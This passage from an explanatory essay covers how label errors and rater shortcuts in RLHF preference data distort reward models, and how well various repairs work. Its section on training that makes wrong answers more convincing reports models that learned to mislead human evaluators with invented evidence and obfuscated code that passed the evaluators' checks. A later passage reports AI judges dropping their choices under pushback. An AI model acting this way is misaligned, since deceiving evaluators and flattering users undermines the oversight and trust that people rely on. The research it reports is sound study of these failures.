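The policy exaggerates the difference further. If the starting model uses both styles equally, honest labels would lead it to write brisk responses 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 77% when it is 3. With the guessers' labels, the figures are 80% and 98%. At 98%, users who like the friendly style would hardly ever see it. If the guessers wrongly expect everyone to favour friendliness, the brisk response wins only 30% of the time, so the friendly style ranks higher.

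### Experiments with corrupted labels

To measure the damage from bad labels, researchers corrupt a known share of a dataset and train on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this with small models from Google's T5 family in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They had a large reward model label responses written by a smaller language model, and treated those labels as correct. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation.

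They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, using three methods. One flipped labels at random, another made mistakes more likely when the two scores were close, and the third added random errors to the scores. They then trained the small model on the labels with DPO and used the large reward model to measure how often its responses beat those of the untrained version.

Up to an error rate of 30%, each extra ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% and did harm only when the labels were pure noise. The three methods did about equal damage, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters more than its type. But none of their methods tied the errors to a feature of the text such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shortcut rules.

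Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for bad labels in real data instead of creating them (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024). They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the gaps between the models' scores for the two responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the response that the rater had rejected.

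They then sorted the pairs by this average and trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the two lowest tenths predicted preferences worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths improved the results, so those labels contained information but pointed the wrong way. In separate validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

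This is good evidence that the models can find labels that clash with the rest of the dataset, but weaker evidence that those labels were wrong. Like Cleanlab, the models can flag careful raters as careless when those raters are in the minority, and GPT-4's judgments can't show which labels are right if they tend to favor the same answers as the majority.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset because they conflicted with a model's judgments. DPO training on the altered labels produced larger improvements than training on the originals. The reversals probably removed more mistakes than they introduced, unless whoever judged the final responses shared the biases of the model that chose which labels to reverse.

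In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters after swapping between 0 and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels. The smaller model's average score gap halved once 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%. Accuracy, the figure developers usually check, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were wrong and stayed above 61% until the error rate passed 30%.

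This fits the derivation, because random errors shrink score gaps long before they change which response scores higher, and accuracy depends only on the order. But Wu also found that the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, which the derivation doesn't predict. Purely random labels don't favour long responses, so the tendency probably came from the starting model or the training procedure. The two correlations may not be strictly comparable, because Wu writes them with different symbols. Even so, random errors may make reward models favour long responses more than the derivation suggests.

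Wu then swapped the labels on only the closest 30% of pairs, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Swapping the clearest 30% instead left most of it intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close pairs changed which response scored higher in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones. Wu suggests that errors on close pairs do more damage, even though a wrong label on a clear pair is a bigger mistake, because close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what the model learns. Close pairs also take the most reading to judge, so a rater in a hurry has the strongest reason to take a shortcut on them.

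In the last part of the experiment, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored that choice with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of selection shrank as the error rate rose, and at 50% the selected responses were no better than random picks. Each corrupted model's top score still rose steadily with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought selection was working. The uncorrupted model was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, so the test measures damage relative to those labels, not to the truth.

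Work on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", has a limitation similar to that of the 2024 experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes corrupting up to 100% of such labels, either by replacing them with random ones or by moving them one step along the scale. It calls the second method systematic, but each label is as likely to move up as down. The errors therefore have no shared direction, unlike those raters would make if they all chose "slightly better" to avoid writing a justification.

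### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on imperfect rewards affects the people who judge it. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

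The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One reward model imitated evaluators who were told to do their best and had no time limit. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' responses. For programming, the researchers gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule after seeing that most people relied on two or three simple tests to check programs.

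Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge outputs for 250 questions in each task, without telling them whether an output came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Approval of outputs | Mistaken judgements | Approval of wrong outputs |
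|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluators without time limits | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In question answering, the trained models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the evaluators relied on tests they wrote. The code often passed all of these tests but failed the full set.

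These evaluators were not gaming the task. They earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is about five times what an ordinary reader can read in that time. Their conditions resemble those of a conscientious rater with a short timer.

The results therefore show that a policy can learn to exploit human weaknesses without any gamed labels. The programming test comes closest to showing what a shortcut rule adds, because its reward copied the shortcut people take when they check code in a hurry. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

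The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Wen and colleagues also didn't test people with more time or different levels of skill. If the effect holds for current models, it would make the next round of rating harder, because raters would have to find mistakes in responses that training had made more convincing.

### Repairs that assume random errors

Label smoothing, one of the oldest repairs, treats every label as slightly uncertain. The developer might train the reward model to expect the chosen response to win 90% of the time instead of 100%. This limits the harm from unanimous labels, because the score gap stops growing at about 2.2. But it applies equally to real consensus and to consensus created by agreement-seeking. It also doesn't correct the reversed pair, since a win rate of 42% becomes about 44%, which is still below half.

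Smoothing can still help for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the pairs with the strongest preferences, it quickly fitted them by learning surface patterns. Softer labels slowed this down and improved the results.

Another repair tries to subtract the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version called Robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. The method adjusts the training loss, which has the same effect as replacing each observed win rate with

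$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{\text{observed win rate} - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

If 30% of labels are coin flips, $\epsilon$ is 15%, because half the flips land on the answer a careful rater would have given. The developer would get the same 15% from an audit if the careless raters chose by length and the longer response was better half the time. The correction has very different effects in the two cases:

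| Pair | Careful raters | Coin flips, before and after | Choosing by length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, better response longer | 80% | 71% → 80% | 86% → 101% |
| Clear, better response shorter | 80% | 71% → 80% | 56% → 59% |
| Close, better response longer | 60% | 57% → 60% | 72% → 81% |
| Close, better response shorter | 60% | 57% → 60% | 42% → 39% |

The correction works perfectly when raters choose by coin flip, but it makes the bias worse when they choose by length. One corrected win rate comes out at 101%, which no finite gap in scores can produce, so training would keep widening the gap until something else stopped it.

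Research on raters also often assumes random errors, as in the coin-flip model that Liu and colleagues use for self-consistency checks. Pan and colleagues object that noise in preference data typically depends on the pair, because ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Accounting for ambiguity is an improvement, but errors that depend on it can still favor no particular kind of response. The most troublesome error here depends on which response is longer.

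### Repairs that look for particular bad labels

Filtering removes doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which their large reward model was confident which response was better. With a suitable threshold, this improved results for the two methods that produced more errors on close pairs, even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help with labels flipped at random, because those errors were just as common in the remaining pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also reports better results from a filtered part of HH-RLHF than from the whole dataset.

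However, a developer doesn't know which responses are truly better and must filter with a reward model trained on the same labels. In the length example, suppose the developer keeps only pairs in which the reward model gives one response at least a 70% chance of winning. This keeps the pairs with win rates of 86% and 72% and drops those with 56% and 42%. The better response is also the longer one in every remaining pair, so the filtered data contains no evidence from which a reward model could learn that short answers can be better.

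Newer methods evaluate each label separately and can reverse it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the model's predictions keep a weight of 1, labels that strongly conflict with them get a lower weight, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The procedure alternates between adjusting the weights and retraining the model.

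They also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. If correct and reversed labels are equally likely, even the best possible test that knows the true score gap $d$ misjudges a label with probability $1/(1 + e^{|d|})$. That is 20% for the clear pair and 40% for the close one. Shortcuts reverse the order of close pairs, so the labels that most need correcting are the hardest to identify.

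Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels used to fine-tune a language model with a weighting method. The model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose, and it beat a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The method may have also corrected mistakes in the original labels, or the weighting may help for some other reason.

The method assumes that most labels are reliable and that the first round of training teaches the model roughly the right preferences, but it doesn't assume that errors are random. If the first round teaches the model to favour length, the labels that conflict most with its scores will include those of careful raters who chose a short answer, and the method may reverse those labels.

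Removing bad raters avoids the need to judge individual labels, but the result depends on which raters the supplier removes. Suppose 30 of 100 raters choose the longer response regardless of quality, and the supplier removes half of them. The remaining 15 make up about 18% of the team, and a better but shorter response needs support from about 61% of careful raters to win a majority, down from 71%. If the supplier instead removes 20 careful raters because they often disagree with their colleagues, the raters who choose by length make up 37.5% of the team, and the better response needs support from 80% of the remaining careful raters.

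### Modelling raters and removing biases

A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can keep everybody and estimate their habits. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a separate bias for each rater to the training formula. Applied to length, the idea is roughly

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + b_j(\ell_A - \ell_B)]}}$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the responses and $b_j$ measures how much rater $j$ favours length. After training, the developer discards the $b_j$ terms and keeps the rest.

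This approach suits the problem better than a single error rate because it models the direction of the mistakes. However, the labels show only how raters differ from one another. If one rater's bias is 0.8 higher than another's, the true values might be 0.8 and 0, or 1.3 and 0.5 with the shared 0.5 hidden in the scores. To set the zero point, the developer needs some raters known to read carefully, or trusted judgements on a sample of pairs. Otherwise, a habit that the whole team shares would stay in the reward model. The method also needs rater identities, which suppliers have but public datasets often omit.

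Influence functions, another way to use trusted judgements, estimate how much each training label changes a model's performance on a separate set of examples. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests whether they can identify labels biased towards length or flattery in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The method is promising for finding errors that many raters share, because it compares labels with an outside standard instead of with each other. But it loses this advantage if raters with the same habits labelled the separate examples.

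Developers can also target a known bias directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes creating a worse version of a response, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, and labeling the worse version as the loser. Before these examples were added, the preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations across several such biases. Afterwards, the average mismatch fell by 6.9%, which left much of it in place. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a related approach that trains on selected ties to weaken the model's reliance on irrelevant features.

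Correcting one bias can leave others in place or make them more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a policy which can no longer gain from length will exploit whatever other feature the scores still favour. It also cites evidence that two common ways of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer who removes the influence of length completely treats every preference for a longer answer as rater laziness, even when the rater wanted the detail.

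### Mixing in AI labels

Adding labels from a language model helps only if its mistakes differ from the raters'. Suppose raters pick the longer response regardless of quality in 30% of their labels, and the developer adds an equal number of AI labels that are as good as a careful rater's. The share of labels based on length falls to 15%, and the better but shorter response in the close pair wins 51% of the time, which puts the pair in the right order. If the model favours length as often as the raters do, nothing improves. And if the raters copied their labels from the same model, adding its labels gives its mistakes more weight.

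AI labels are not clearly more accurate than human ones. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates. On the MT-Bench benchmark, these were 19–37% for human labels and 15–34% for AI labels. The ranges overlap so much that the choice between human and AI labels should depend more on the kinds of mistakes each contains than on their error rates.

An AI judge can also change its answer under pressure. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between responses and then pressed them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. So if a rater forms a quick opinion, asks a chatbot to confirm it, and pushes back when it disagrees, the chatbot may return the rater's own answer with a better explanation.

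### Whether large datasets average out mistakes

People often answer these worries by saying that mistakes cancel out when there are enough labels, which is true of coin flips. Suppose 101 people label the close pair and the majority decides. If 30% of the labels are coin flips, the majority picks the better response about 92% of the time, compared with 57% for a single label. To reach the same confidence as with careful raters, the developer needs roughly twice as many labels.

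If the better response is shorter and the 30% go to the longer one instead, a single label is right 42% of the time and the majority of 101 labels is right only about 5%. More data then makes the reward model more likely to score the worse response higher. Shapira and colleagues' result for unlimited data is the extreme case.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* draws the same distinction for raters under strain. Averaging cancels errors if they are independent and centred on the right answer. If strain pushes judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when raters never influence each other. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about strain, but the statistical point also applies to shortcut rules.

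Correlation between raters causes a further problem, because it makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If $n$ labels on the same question have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 labels are worth about 20.

Shortcuts can cancel out if raters use opposing ones. If raters give 15% of labels to the longer response and 15% to the shorter one, regardless of quality, the better response wins 71% of clear pairs whatever its length, the same as if those 30% of labels were coin flips. The reply about large datasets therefore depends on raters taking shortcuts in different directions, which is hard to assume given the length imbalances in preference datasets.

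### Copying and model collapse

Some critics predict a much worse outcome called model collapse, which happens when each new model trains on text written by the previous one. Rare words and ideas disappear first, and after enough generations the output becomes repetitive or meaningless. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

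The result depends heavily on whether developers keep the human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that performance kept getting worse when synthetic text replaced the original data in each generation, but stayed stable when they added the synthetic text to the original data. Developers usually keep their human-written data, so some copying by raters is unlikely to cause a collapse.

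Both sets of experiments involve material that a model learns to imitate, so they apply most directly to demonstrations written by raters. In the crowdwork studies, chatbot-assisted summaries were much more alike than the others, so a project that pays for ideal responses and receives chatbot prose would lose variety even if the model did not collapse.

Copied preference labels have a different effect over time. Suppose that in every round of training, 30% of the labels copy the choices of the previous round's model, and the rest come from careful raters. If the first model is wrong about a clear pair, 56% of the labels still favor the better response, so the next model gets it right. The copied labels then favor the better response too, which raises its share to 86%.

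If the first model is wrong about a close pair, the better response wins only 42% of the time. The next model makes the same mistake, raters copy it again, and the figure stays at 42% in every later round. The careful raters never outvote the mistake, though it doesn't grow as it would in a collapse. If more than 37.5% of the labels were copied, mistakes about clear pairs would persist in the same way.
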